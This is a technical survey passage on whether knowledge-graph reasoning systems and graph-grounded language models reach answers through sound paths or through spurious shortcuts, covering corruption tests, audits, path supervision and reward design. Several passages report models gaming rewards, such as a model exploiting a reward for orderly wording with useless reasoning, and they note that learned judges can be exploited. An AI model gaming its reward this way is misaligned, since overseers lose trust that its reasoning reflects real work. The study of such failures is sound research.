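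The experiments covered two tasks, commonsense question answering and recommendation. For question answering, the models RN and MHGRN combine a text encoder with facts from ConceptNet, a graph of everyday knowledge, to answer multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA (CSQA) and OpenBookQA (OBQA). For recommendation, KGCN and RippleNet use a graph of facts about items to predict what a user of Last.FM or MovieLens will like. All four models use attention, a set of learned weights over parts of the graph, and researchers had presented the parts with the highest weights as explanations.

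There were five kinds of corruption:

- swapping the relations of randomly chosen pairs of edges;
- replacing each relation with the least plausible one available;
- rewiring each edge to an entity that was not a neighbour of its source;
- deleting all but ten edges;
- replacing relations under the control of a reinforcement-learning policy, which earned a reward for keeping the model accurate while choosing only implausible relations.

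The table gives accuracy for the questions and AUC for the recommendations. AUC is the chance, in percent, that the model ranks an item the user likes above one the user doesn't. "No graph" refers to a model without graph input.

| | CSQA: RN | CSQA: MHGRN | OBQA: RN | OBQA: MHGRN | Last.FM: KGCN | Last.FM: RippleNet | MovieLens: KGCN | MovieLens: RippleNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
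| No graph | 53.4 | 53.4 | 62.0 | 62.0 | 50.8 | 50.8 | 91.3 | 91.3 |
| Original graph | 56.9 | 57.2 | 66.8 | 68.0 | 56.0 | 56.2 | 96.6 | 97.5 |
| Relations swapped | 53.4 | 53.4 | 67.0 | 67.3 | 56.0 | 56.2 | 96.6 | 97.5 |
| Relations replaced | 53.4 | 52.2 | 66.8 | 67.6 | 56.0 | 56.2 | 96.5 | 97.5 |
| Edges rewired | 53.4 | 52.2 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 56.0 | 53.7 | 96.2 | 93.4 |
| Edges deleted | 52.2 | 51.0 | 66.8 | 67.6 | 51.0 | 46.0 | 90.4 | 90.2 |
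| Relations replaced by the learned policy | 55.2 | 55.5 | 67.3 | 67.7 | 56.0 | 56.3 | 96.5 | 97.3 |

The most damaging result is on OpenBookQA, where the models kept nearly all of their advantage over the version without a graph even when almost no edges were left. Facts in the graph therefore can't have produced that advantage at test time. Raman and colleagues also replaced the model's summary of the graph with zeros, and accuracy was still 64.8% for RN and 66.4% for MHGRN. More than half of the graph's apparent benefit thus remained without any graph information, and probably came from some effect of training with a graph.

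The recommenders did not rely on relation labels, but they sometimes relied on the connections. Rewiring the connections lowered RippleNet's score by 2.5 points on Last.FM and 4 on MovieLens, and deleting them removed the whole benefit of the graph for both models.

On CommonsenseQA, by contrast, all four simple corruptions reduced accuracy to or below the level reached without a graph, which is what should happen if the models use the relations. Only the learned policy preserved part of the graph's benefit, just over half, and it did so by searching for labels that kept the models accurate. Its graph looks like nonsense to a person, but the labels may still encode information that the model can use. The result therefore shows that a model can work with an explanation that is meaningless to people, but not that the model ignored the relations in the original graph.

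Raman and colleagues also had three people rate MHGRN's paths. For 30 correctly answered questions from each dataset, they took the path that MHGRN weighted most highly for each answer option. The raters scored each path from 0 to 1 on whether it made sense (readability) and whether it was relevant to the question and that option (usability).

| | CSQA: readability | CSQA: usability | OBQA: readability | OBQA: usability |
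|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original graph | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Learned policy's graph | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Human raters found even the original graph's paths almost useless. Their ratings are weak evidence, though, because the raters agreed only slightly (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement) and most of the paths led to wrong options, for which a relevant path may not exist.

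None of these models walks a graph, so the test needs changes before it can reveal much about an agent that does. A multiple-choice model can still use the question's text when the graph is altered, but an agent that walks the graph has nothing else to use. After rewiring or mass deletion, it usually can't reach the right answer, whether or not its policy is sound. Relabelling is more suitable because every entity stays reachable. If the agent still reaches the United States with the labels scrambled, it is relying on the entities at the ends of the links. If its accuracy collapses, it is relying on the labels, but that doesn't rule out a shortcut, because the stranger path also depends on labels.

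Changing a single, carefully chosen fact is more informative than making a larger change. A tester can change a fact that should determine the answer, such as a recorded cause of death, and check whether the answer changes accordingly, or change a fact that should be irrelevant and check whether the answer stays the same. Someone has to decide beforehand which facts are relevant, so this test requires the human judgement that the automatic tests were meant to avoid.

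### New entities and new graphs

A policy that has memorised routes for particular people should fail on people who were not in its training data. Testing this on Lin and colleagues' graph-walking agent takes some preparation, because the agent has a trained vector for every entity and a new entity has none. One solution is to set all entity vectors to zero, as Das and colleagues did for MINERVA on UMLS and Kinship. The policy then uses only relations to choose its steps, so it can run on any graph with the same relations.

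The usual test graphs for unseen entities contain their own shortcut, which Shomer and colleagues traced to the way researchers build them. The procedure picks random seed entities and uses everything within two steps of them as the training graph. It then deletes those links and samples a test graph from what is left. Two entities that share a fact usually have several short connections, so they stay close after the deletion, while unrelated entities end up farther apart. Distance therefore helps identify the right answer, and the blind PageRank baseline, which scored 2.7% on FB15K-237, averages 42.7% on four such graphs made from it.

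Shomer and colleagues instead split a graph into communities with many links inside and few between them, then train on one community and test on others. On graphs made from WN18RR, this lowered the blind baseline's top-ten score from 66.0% to about 46%. The score of NeuralLP, which learns rules over paths, fell from 67.6% to 26.4%, well below that of the blind baseline, which doesn't use relations at all. A good transfer score therefore means little without a blind baseline's score on the same graph.

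Testing transfer between very similar graphs also misses statistical shortcuts. If 80% of the people in the new graph died of natural causes too, a policy that always gives this answer will be just as accurate there. The test can only expose the shortcut if the new graph differs in the regularity the policy is suspected of using.

### A worked audit

Suppose a small policy answers two kinds of test query. All the numbers here are invented.

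The first kind asks where 20 people studied. Ten of the queries are seen, meaning that they also appeared in training, with a different answer. In this version of the toy graph, Tom studied at both Carnegie Mellon and MIT, but training included only the first fact. The policy found Carnegie Mellon by the stranger path, through Jerry, who had visited both universities. In the test, the scoring removes Carnegie Mellon because it is a known answer, and MIT moves up to first. The policy has memorised similar coincidences for the other people in the training queries.

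The second kind covers the 100 people in the earlier manner-of-death example, 24 of whom have a recorded natural cause of death. The policy always follows the path through the city, so it answers "natural causes" for everyone.

| Test | Where people studied (coincidences) | How people died (statistical shortcut) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 9 of 20 right | 80 of 100 right |
| Always give the most common answer | Baseline gets 2 right: **missed** | Baseline gets the same 80 right: **caught** |
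| Compare seen and unseen queries | 8 of 10 against 1 of 10: **caught** | All unseen, still 80%: **missed** |
| Hide the query relation and retrain | 7 of 20 right: **caught** | 3 of 100 right: **missed** |
| Delete the last link of the path | 1 of 9 right answers survives: **missed** | 78 of 80 survive: **caught** |
| Change one fact | Jerry visited Stanford instead of MIT, and Tom's answer becomes Stanford: **caught** | A heart attack becomes a car crash for 24 people, and no answer changes: **caught** |
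| New people from the same graph | 1 of 20 right: **caught** | 80% right: **missed** |
| New graph where 40% died naturally | No such queries | 40% right: **caught** |

Hiding the relation hardly affects the first policy because most of its sources appear in training with only one kind of query, so the person's identity is enough to trigger the memorised route. Deleting a link doesn't distinguish coincidental paths from sound ones, since the answer is lost in both cases. The shortcut still reaches the answer after the same deletion because many other people in the city died naturally.

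Changing one fact reveals both faults, but only where the graph has a suitable fact to change. One policy in the earlier example uses the city only when no cause is recorded. It scores 6 higher than always giving the most common answer, and it switches its answer correctly for all 24 people when their recorded cause is changed from a heart attack to a car crash. The other 70 people have no recorded cause to change, so an auditor who changed only recorded causes would find no fault with this policy, even though it reaches most of its right answers through the city.

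## Language models trained to generate relation paths

The agents described so far answer queries such as (Tom, educatedAt, ?), which name one of the graph's own relations. Researchers have also trained language models to turn questions in ordinary language into relation paths. A program follows the path through the graph, and a language model writes the answer from what the program finds. Most of these systems learn from questions paired with answers but not with correct paths, so spurious paths occur in them too.

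Most of this work uses two benchmarks, both built on Freebase. WebQSP has 2,826 training and 1,628 test questions, which come from Google searches and take one or two steps in the graph to answer. CWQ extends WebQSP's questions to as many as four steps, often with several conditions, and has 27,639 training and 3,531 test questions.

### Shortest paths as training targets

*Reasoning on Graphs* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced RoG, a system built on a language model with 7 billion parameters. For each question, RoG generates three relation paths. A search then finds every walk that starts at the entity named in the question and follows one of those paths. The same language model reads these walks and answers the question.

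A language model doesn't know the names of Freebase's relations in advance, so it needs example paths to imitate. Luo and colleagues call a relation path "valid" if it connects the question's entity to a known answer. They keep the shortest of these paths, $\mathcal{Z}^*$, and train the model to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{plan}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{Z}^*|}\sum_{z \in \mathcal{Z}^*} \log P_\theta(z \mid q),$$

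where $P_\theta(z \mid q)$ is the probability that the model generates path $z$ for question $q$. This is answer-derived supervision, in a less selective form than DIVINE's. The formula gives all the listed paths equal weight, like Guu and colleagues' update with $\beta = 0$, so a spurious path on the list counts for as much as a sound one.

Sometimes the list contains only the spurious path. Suppose a question asks for the nationality of Elon Musk's sibling. In an example from *Reward on Path*, by Gao and colleagues, the relation path "sibling, then nationality" leads from Elon Musk through Kimbal Musk to the USA, Canada and South Africa. If the graph gives Elon Musk the same three nationalities, the single link "nationality" reaches the same answers without going through the sibling. This path is also shorter, so RoG would be trained to generate it and not the correct path for this question.

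Two paths can also tie for shortest. *Learning Efficient and Generalizable Graph Retriever for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about a film in which Tupac played opposite a character called Woodson. Two paths reach *Gridlock'd* in two steps, one through his acting role and the other through a music recording.

RoG's top answer was right for 85.7% of WebQSP questions and 62.6% of CWQ questions. Luo and colleagues describe its paths as faithful, but their numerical evidence is that the paths reach more of the right answers as the model generates more of them, and spurious paths also reach right answers. When they counted every entity at the end of a generated path as an answer, average precision (the share of proposed answers that are right) was only 46.9% on WebQSP and 18.9% on CWQ. Precision rose to 74.8% and 57.7% when the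 language model selected from those entities, so much of RoG's accuracy comes from the model that selects answers from the paths.

### How often the shortest path is the wrong one

Measuring the damage requires questions whose supporting facts are known. In *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs*, Cattaneo, Luschi and Justus (2025) had GPT-4.1 write questions from random pieces of Wikidata and give, for each question, the facts needed to answer it and a formal query. A program ran the queries to check the answers. The dataset has 32,099 questions.

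One question asks for the canonization status of Gregory the Illuminator's grandchild. The right path goes from Gregory to his child, then to his grandchild, and then to "saint". The shortest path goes from Gregory to "saint" in one step, because he was also a saint. For questions that need four steps, only 13% of the triples on the shortest paths belong to the supporting facts, and more than 72% of the supporting facts are not on any shortest path.

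Cattaneo and colleagues then trained each of three systems twice, once on shortest paths and once on the true supporting facts. SR and RoG generate relation paths, while SubgraphRAG scores triples one by one and retrieves the 200 highest-scoring ones. GPT-5-mini wrote the final answers in every case.

| System | Questions with a right answer: shortest paths | Questions with a right answer: true facts | Retrieved triples that are needed: shortest paths | Retrieved triples that are needed: true facts |
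|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR | 45.3% | 51.8% | 3.8% | 3.4% |
| RoG | 64.2% | 67.5% | 10.0% | 24.0% |
| SubgraphRAG | 75.1% | 78.2% | 1.2% | 1.3% |

Better supervision helped all three on multi-step questions and made almost no difference on one-step questions. But accuracy is an even weaker sign of path quality here than it was for graph walkers. RoG's retrieval became more than twice as precise, yet its accuracy rose by only 3 points. Nearly 99% of the triples SubgraphRAG retrieved were unnecessary, but it did best because it also retrieved more of the necessary ones and GPT-5-mini could pick them out.

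### Equal credit within a group

RoG learns by imitation alone. Later systems add reinforcement learning, often with GRPO, which, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), comes from DeepSeekMath, a project to train a language model for mathematics. For each question, the current model generates a group of $G$ outputs, and a program gives each one a reward $R^i$. GRPO turns the reward into an advantage by comparing it with the rest of the group:

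$$\hat{A}^i = \frac{R^i - \text{mean}(R^1, \dots, R^G)}{\text{std}(R^1, \dots, R^G)}.$$

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. It also clips each change to limit how much one group can alter the model. The group's average reward replaces the separate network that an older method, PPO, trains to predict rewards. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that when the reward depends only on the outcome, every token of an output gets the same advantage. REINFORCE similarly gives every step of a walk the same credit.

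The reward is often binary, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), with 1 for a right answer and 0 for any other. Suppose the model generates eight paths for the question about Musk's sibling. Six are "nationality", one is "sibling, then nationality", and one reaches no right answer. The mean reward is 7/8 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so each of the seven successful paths gets an advantage of 0.38 and the failure gets −2.65. The formula does not distinguish the sound path from the other six, which together get six times as much reinforcement, so the same feedback loop arises as with policy gradients.

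If all eight paths were "nationality", every advantage would be 0. The model would learn nothing more from this question because it has already solved the question by this measure.

### Learning a path score from the answers

Gao and colleagues try to tell successful paths apart without human labels or a language model's judgement. Their method, RoP, trains a small scoring model, then uses its scores to train the path generator.

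1. For each training question, a search collects every relation path of up to two steps (three on CWQ) that reaches a known answer. It adds a random sample of paths that don't, 50 on WebQSP and 200 on CWQ.
2. The scoring model reads the question and the names of the relations on a path and gives the pair a score $s$. It has only 0.5 million trainable parameters, on top of a text encoder that stays fixed.
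3. All paths that reach the same answer form a bag, and the scoring model earns credit for the bag as a whole.
4. Each path also incurs a penalty of its own if it leads to entities that are not answers.
5. The generator, a language model with 8 billion parameters, learns to imitate the answer-reaching paths in proportion to $e^s$, where RoG would weight them equally. Gao and colleagues call this distillation.
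6. GRPO then trains the generator on its own paths, in groups of eight. A path that reaches an answer earns $\sigma(s)$, the score squeezed to between 0 and 1, and any other path earns 0.

The graded reward in the last step can reverse the outcome of the earlier example. If the scoring model gives "nationality" a reward of 0.2 and "sibling, then nationality" a reward of 0.9, the group's mean is 0.26. Each of the six spurious paths then has an advantage of −0.25, and the sound path has one of 2.55.

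Everything depends on whether the scores are right, and the scoring model has only answers to learn from. For a bag $B$ of paths that reach the same answer, its prediction is

$$\hat{y} = \sum_{i \in B} \omega_i\, \sigma(s_i), \qquad \omega_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in B} e^{s_j}},$$

and training minimises $-\log \hat{y}$. One high-scoring path is enough to make $\hat{y}$ large, so the others can score low at little cost. Answer-derived supervision of the usual kind would demand a high score for all of them.

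However, the bag doesn't favour the sound path. The formula pushes two paths equally hard if they start with equal scores, but it pushes a path with a score of 1 up nearly nine times as hard as one with a score of 0. An early lead therefore grows here too, and the sound path depends on the penalties and the other training questions to get that lead.

### Answer impurity

The penalty in step 4 is proportional to a path's answer impurity, the share of the entities it retrieves that are not answers. If $\mathcal{E}_z$ is the set of entities that path $z$ reaches from the question's entity and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of known answers, then

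$$\xi_z = 1 - \frac{|\mathcal{E}_z \cap \mathcal{A}|}{|\mathcal{E}_z|}.$$

For the question of which countries border Spain, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong GraphRAG*, mention a spurious path that reaches Portugal through the euro, which both countries use. In a small hypothetical graph, Spain's neighbours are Portugal, France, Andorra and Morocco, and the countries that use the euro are Spain, Portugal, France, Andorra, Germany, Italy, Ireland and Finland. The euro path reaches all eight euro users, five of which are not answers, so its impurity is 5/8. The path along the "borders" relation has an impurity of 0.

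Path spuriousness (PS), the share of walks along the same relations that end at a wrong answer, is also 5/8 for the euro path, because exactly one walk leads to each country. PS and impurity differ when many walks end at the same entity, because PS counts walks and impurity counts distinct entities. In the invented graph where 80 of 100 people died of natural causes and the rest in accidents, the path through other people who died in the same city has a PS of 0.2 for someone who died naturally, but an impurity of 0.5, because it reaches only two entities, "natural causes" and "accident".

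Impurity is stricter with this statistical shortcut, but not for a very good reason. It would still be 0.5 whether only one person in the city had died in an accident or all but one had. It can also be too strict with sound paths. If Tom has ten teachers at MIT and one at a school he never attended, the teacher path has a PS of 1/11 but an impurity of 1/2.

Neither measure penalizes the path from Elon Musk to his own nationalities. All three entities it reaches are answers, so it scores a perfect 0 on both. RoP can learn that this path is wrong only from questions about people whose siblings have a different nationality, where "nationality" leads to non-answers and incurs a penalty. Because one scoring model serves all questions, the coincidences should largely cancel, as Guu and colleagues expected of spurious programs. But most siblings share a nationality, so this shortcut usually works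 and only a minority of the questions can correct it.

### Does the learned score find the right path?

Both benchmarks pair each question with a query in SPARQL, a formal language for searching graphs. Gao and colleagues used the relation path in that query as the reference. From each benchmark, they sampled 200 training questions with more than one path that reached an answer, and checked how often different scores ranked the reference path first.

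| How the paths are ranked | WebQSP | CWQ |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of question and path embeddings | 56.9% | 29.3% |
| Overlap (F1) between retrieved entities and known answers | 71.3% | 22.2% |
| Scoring model trained to treat all answer-reaching paths as correct | 55.7% | 25.7% |
| GPT-4o | 88.6% | 56.5% |
| RoP's learned score | 90.2% | 71.8% |

On WebQSP, the learned score beats GPT-4o by about three questions in 200, which could be chance. Its lead on CWQ is too large to be chance. The scoring model had trained on these questions, though without seeing the reference paths. It also came first on the development sets, which it had not trained on, with 88.3% against GPT-4o's 83.3% on WebQSP and 70.3% against 59.7% on CWQ.

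The second row covers what a program can learn from comparing a path's results with the answers to that one question. On CWQ this works worse than comparing the wording, probably because many CWQ questions combine conditions. If a question asks which country borders Spain and has Lisbon as its capital, the "borders" path from Spain correctly retrieves four countries, and the second condition rules out three. The path therefore has an impurity of 0.75, even though following it is half of the correct reasoning.

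The next table gives the F1 of the final answers, which GPT-4o wrote from the generated paths in every row.

| Training | WebQSP | CWQ |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, then GRPO with a binary answer reward | 77.8 | 59.5 |
| Distillation only | 80.8 | 61.5 |
| Distillation, then GRPO with a binary answer reward | 80.6 | 61.0 |
| Distillation, then GRPO with answer overlap (F1) as the reward | 80.9 | 60.4 |
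| Distillation, then GRPO with the learned score (full RoP) | 81.9 | 62.8 |
| GRPO with the learned score, no distillation | 44.9 | 37.2 |
| Full RoP, but the scoring model can't see the question | 62.6 | 46.8 |

After distillation, GRPO with a binary reward adds nothing to F1, while GRPO with the learned score adds 1.1 and 1.3 points. These gains are small, given that full RoP's F1 on WebQSP had a standard deviation of 0.6 over three runs. The learned score adds more in total (4.1 and 3.3 points over the first row) because it also improves distillation.

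Without distillation, GRPO fails badly even with the learned score. The untrained generator probably produces few paths that exist in Freebase, so it rarely receives a reward. DeepPath's agent had the same problem in 2017 and also had to be trained to imitate known paths first.

In the last row, only the scoring model lost access to the question. The generator and GPT-4o still received it, and the generator's examples still reached that question's answers. The F1 of 62.6, about three quarters of the full system's 81.9, therefore doesn't show that the system can answer most questions without reading them. The first row is a more telling comparison. It uses no learned score and does 15 and 13 points better, so a score that favors the same paths for every question does more harm than treating all answer-reaching paths alike.

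Gao and colleagues also trained RoG on the highest-scoring path for each question instead of all the shortest paths. Its F1 rose from 67.0 to 72.4 on WebQSP and from 53.6 to 57.7 on CWQ. Nothing else about RoG changed, so this is good evidence that the scores carry useful information.

### One annotated path as the standard

A question can have more than one good path, so the reference path is a convenient but imperfect standard. Gao and colleagues illustrate the benefit of RoP with the question "Who were Demeter's siblings?" A version trained without the learned score followed a path from Demeter to her parents and then to their children, reaching Hera, Poseidon, Hestia, Hades and Zeus. They call this path spurious. RoP used the graph's "siblings" relation and reached only Zeus, the only answer the benchmark lists.

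In Greek mythology, all five are Demeter's siblings, and the other children of a person's parents are siblings by definition. The rejected path is therefore sound and gives the complete answer. But the benchmark's answer is incomplete, which gives the path an impurity of 4/5, so training would discourage it.

Cattaneo and colleagues also found harmless shortcuts in their own dataset. One question asks for the country of the administrative region that contains the Dutch village of Nieuw-Weerdinge. The reference path goes through the municipality of Emmen, but the village's direct link to the Netherlands answers the question just as well. Many relations in Wikidata also have an inverse, such as "child" and "father", so two paths can express the same reasoning.

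The listed answers are often wrong as well. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, checked 100 WebQSP and 300 CWQ examples by hand and judged only 52% and 49.3% correct, respectively. Some answers are out of date. For example, Ollanta Humala is listed as the current president of Peru, though he left office in 2016. Others don't fit the question, such as "2005" for "Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis?" Supervision derived from that answer would train the model to follow paths from Murray to the year 2005.

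The two measures of success are also connected, because the answers and the reference path in WebQSP and CWQ come from the same annotated query. A system that learns to reproduce the answers exactly will therefore tend to find the reference path, whether or not it is the best explanation. The 71.8% on CWQ shows that the scoring model can recover how an annotator translated a question into a query. Unlike Lv and colleagues, who studied graph walkers, Gao and colleagues did not ask people to judge the paths.

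### Language models as filters

The main alternative is to have a language model read the candidate paths and discard the bad ones. Yao and colleagues do this in RAPL. They collect paths from the question's entity to the answer that are up to two steps longer than the shortest, since a longer path may be better. GPT-4o then selects the paths that fit the question, and a graph neural network, which passes information along the links of the graph, learns to retrieve such paths.

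The filter's quality matters a great deal. The table gives RAPL's F1 for three ways of choosing paths, with GPT-4o-mini writing the answers in each case.

| Source of the training paths | WebQSP | CWQ |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths, no filter | 78.6 | 54.7 |
| Filtered by GPT-4o-mini | 78.6 | 54.6 |
| Filtered by GPT-4o | 79.8 | 56.8 |

The smaller model's choices were no better than the shortest paths, and even GPT-4o's added only about one and two points.

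Zou and colleagues had more success with small models in a system called ReG. They supplement the shortest paths with the immediate neighbours of the question's entity and of the answers, because a path to the answer can omit facts that the question needs. For instance, one of their questions asks about a rocket engine's chamber pressure, which a path from liquid oxygen to an engine that burns it does not include. They then merge paths with the same relations, which cuts the average number of candidates from 275 to 14 on a third benchmark, GrailQA. A language model chooses among the remaining candidates using worked examples.

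Filtering the training paths with GPT-4o-mini raised ReG's F1 on CWQ from 57.6 to 60.6, and filtering them with a LLaMA model with 8 billion parameters raised it to 60.1. On WebQSP, the gains were 0.4 and 1.4 points, respectively. Training only on the paths that both models chose gave 59.4 on CWQ, lower than training on either model's choices alone.

Zou and colleagues also report that ReG does better with 5% of the CWQ training questions than SubgraphRAG does with 80%. They attribute this to cleaner supervision, but ReG also rearranges the retrieved triples into connected chains before the language model reads them. In their ablation on CWQ, the rearrangement added 4.2 points of F1 and the filtered supervision another 2.0.

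Gao and colleagues' main objection to such filters is cost. By their count, RAPL needs one GPT-4o call per training question, or about 93 million tokens for CWQ, costing roughly $318. That is affordable for a single dataset, but cost is a more serious obstacle during reinforcement learning, because the model keeps producing new paths. RoP's GRPO stage on CWQ ran for 7,893 updates of 128 paths each, so scoring every path separately with a language model would take about a million judgements. *Clearing the FoG* (2026) raises the same problem for agents that search a graph, and avoids it by generating questions together with their supporting facts.

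A filter's mistakes also become training data. In the earlier example of a newspaper and the languages of its region, GPT-4o, working as RAPL's filter, selected the shortcut that led straight to the newspaper's own language. In Gao and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o's accuracy fell faster than the learned score's as the number of paths reaching the answer grew. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but no filter can select a sound path that the search has not collected.

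## Language models rewarded for reasoning that follows the graph

In the systems described so far, the path helps produce the answer. A graph walker's answer is the entity where its walk ends, and RoG's language model reads the facts that a relation path retrieves. Newer systems train a language model to write its reasoning in ordinary sentences before giving an answer. This written reasoning is called a trace. The format doesn't ensure that the answer follows from the trace, so the model may recall the answer from its pretraining data, or guess it, and still write a plausible path first.

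This is a new kind of shortcut, in which the path a language model writes can be a good reason for its answer without having influenced it. A walker does reach its answer by following its spurious path, even though that path is a bad reason for the answer.

### Rewarding steps or outcomes

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, as a graph walker's terminal reward does. A process reward also scores the steps. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two on school mathematics in *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*. Training on outcomes gave about as many right answers as training on steps and needed much less human labelling. Getting sound steps too required either feedback on the steps or a learned reward model that imitated such feedback. In their best system, 3.4% of right answers came with faulty reasoning, compared with 14.0% in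 the best earlier system.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) found that process feedback could also improve accuracy. They collected about 800,000 human labels for individual steps in solutions to harder problems and trained a model to score steps. When this model chose among many candidate solutions, it picked a correct one for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for a model trained on outcomes.

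Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (2023) labelled steps automatically. A language model completed the solution several times from each step, and the step's score depended on how often those completions reached the right answer. Because the scores still come from final answers, a step that leads to the right number by luck also scores well.

Neither outcome rewards nor process rewards have proved better in general. The developers of DeepSeek-R1 (2025), an influential reasoning model, rewarded right answers and correct formatting. They reported that process rewards had not worked well because steps were hard to define and to judge, and a model in training could exploit a learned judge. Outcome rewards suit tasks where a program can check the answer, but process rewards become more attractive when the steps can be checked by something more reliable than a learned judge, which a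 knowledge graph seems to make possible.

### A puzzle solved with faulty reasoning

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) give a clear example in *RAGEN* of what an outcome reward does not measure. They trained language models on several small tasks, including Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked targets. The model writes out its reasoning before each set of moves.

In one game, the box is directly above the player, and the target is diagonally up and to the right of the box. The model writes that it has reached the target and needs to push it, although targets don't move. Its first two moves, to the right, hit a wall, and its third, upward, happens to push the box next to the target. The model then writes that it will push a box on its left, where there is none. The moves that follow take it to the side of the box opposite the target. On the third turn it pushes the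 box onto the target and earns the reward for success.

Because the reward covers the whole game, training reinforces the two faulty thoughts along with the moves. The thoughts seem to have mattered little in Sokoban. Their average length fell from 307 tokens to 90 over 200 training steps, and a version trained without them solved 20.7% of the puzzles, compared with 21.5% with them. In a simpler task with a single choice, written thoughts raised the score from 81% to 100%. The main experiments on these tasks used a model with 0.5 billion parameters, so the effects may differ in larger models.

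Wang and colleagues suspect that coherent reasoning and success by trial and error earn the same reward, and they call for rewards that take the reasoning into account.

### Rewards from the path behind the question

Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, take such a reward from the graph. They use a medical graph built on UMLS, the terminology system that the small UMLS benchmark is also named after. A program selects a path, and a language model turns it into a multiple-choice question with four options, typically about a patient. A language model also writes an example trace. Every question therefore comes with a reference path, so this method, unlike RoG's training, doesn't have to search for paths that reach the answer.

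The 24,660 training questions come from paths of one to three links, and the 3,675 test questions from paths of two to five. The model sees only the question and the options, not the graph, so it has to recall the facts from memory, as intended. The issue is whether it recalls the chain of facts or only the answer.

Training has two stages. First, a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters learns to imitate the example traces and answers for about 19,660 questions. Then GRPO trains it on the other 5,000, with two outputs per question. The reward is

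$$R = R_{\text{bin}} + R_{\text{path}}, \qquad R_{\text{path}} = \phi \cdot \min(1.2\,c + 0.3\,h,\; 1.5).$$

$R_{\text{bin}}$ is 0.1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The coverage $c$ is the share of the words in the path's entity names that appear in the trace. The bonus $h$ is 1 if the trace contains at least two of those words and 0 otherwise, and $\phi$ lowers the reward for repetitive text. The formula counts only mentions of entities, not relations, although Kansal and Jha describe it as rewarding the model for applying the facts on the path.

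### Longer paths

The trained model answered 83.6% of the test questions correctly, compared with 76.0% for a model that had only imitated traces for all the training questions. The gain was 7.5 points on four-link questions and 11.1 points on five-link ones, although training included no paths that long. Kansal and Jha conclude that the model learned how to combine facts.

The model was most accurate on the longest paths, scoring 89.3% on five-link questions, which fits that conclusion poorly. If it combined facts one by one, with some risk of error each time, accuracy should fall as paths get longer. The long-path questions may be easier, perhaps because a model can answer them without the whole path.

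One of the paper's examples is a question of this kind. A 17-year-old with Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, needs help to regain weight and muscle during chemotherapy, and the model has to choose the most important consideration. The right option is that some anabolic steroids can cause birth defects. The reference path includes brain tumours and another cancer drug, hydroxycarbamide, as well as pregnancy and the steroid oxandrolone. The model's trace leaves out brain tumours and hydroxycarbamide and argues directly from the steroid to the risk in pregnancy, which is a better reason for the answer than the path. On a training question like this one, the reward would favour a trace that included the two unnecessary concepts.

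### What the path reward adds

The comparison above can't show what the path reward contributes, because the weaker model was trained without reinforcement learning. Kansal and Jha tested the parts of the reward separately on an 8-billion-parameter model.

| Reward after the imitation stage | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 70.86% |
| Path only | 79.29% |
| Answer only (1 or 0) | 79.46% |
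| Answer only (0.1 or −1) | 79.54% |
| Path and answer (1 or 0) | 68.03% |
| Path and answer (0.1 or −1) | 82.20% |

Rewarding the answer alone produced 8.7 of the 11.3 points gained by the best version. The path reward added the other 2.7.

Even that gain is uncertain, because the two combined versions differ by 14 points when they should score about the same. GRPO standardises rewards within each group, so a reward with only two values gives the same update whatever those values are. This explains why the two answer-only versions score almost the same. Adding the path reward should change little, because with two outputs per question the update depends only on which output has the higher reward. The two answer scales can rank the outputs differently only when the wrong output's path reward is larger by between 1.0 and 1.1.

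Results may vary greatly from run to run, or the runs may have differed in some other way. The table may also contain a mistake, since another table in the paper gives exactly 68.03% for a different reward without the imitation stage. Any of these would make a 2.7-point difference hard to interpret.

Without the imitation stage, adding the path reward to the answer reward lowered accuracy by 1.8 to 3.3 points at all three training sizes. Kansal and Jha also tried a reward for orderly thinking, based on the number of words such as "first" and "therefore" and the presence of numbered lists. They report that the model often exploited this reward with useless reasoning. The path reward also counts words, but ones more relevant to the question.

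### Gates, caps and lookups

Four other systems from 2026 reward a model for using the graph. Two come from the same group at Princeton and adapt the formula above. *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* builds its graph from a textbook, and *Repair Before Reinforce* covers diabetes and a stomach disorder. The other two systems let the model use the graph while it answers. *Explore-on-Graph* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts part of the graph in the model's input, and *KG-Hopper* (Wang and Yu, 2026) lets the model look up entities as it reasons.

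| System | What earns the extra reward | Only if the answer is right? | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kansal and Jha | Naming entities on the path | No | 1.5 |
| Neuroscience study | Naming entities on the path | Yes | 0.8 |
| *Repair Before Reinforce* | Naming entities on the path | Yes | 1.5 |
| Yan and colleagues | Naming all three parts of a triple on the path | No | An adjustable weight, $\alpha$ |
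| Wang and Yu | Each graph lookup | No | 0.8 |

Making the path reward conditional on a right answer is called gating. The neuroscience study uses a gate so that a model gets no credit for mentioning the right concepts on the way to a wrong conclusion. It gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and its path reward is

$$R_{\text{path}} = \min\bigl((0.8\,c + 0.3\,h)\,\phi,\; 0.8\bigr) \text{ if the answer is right, and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

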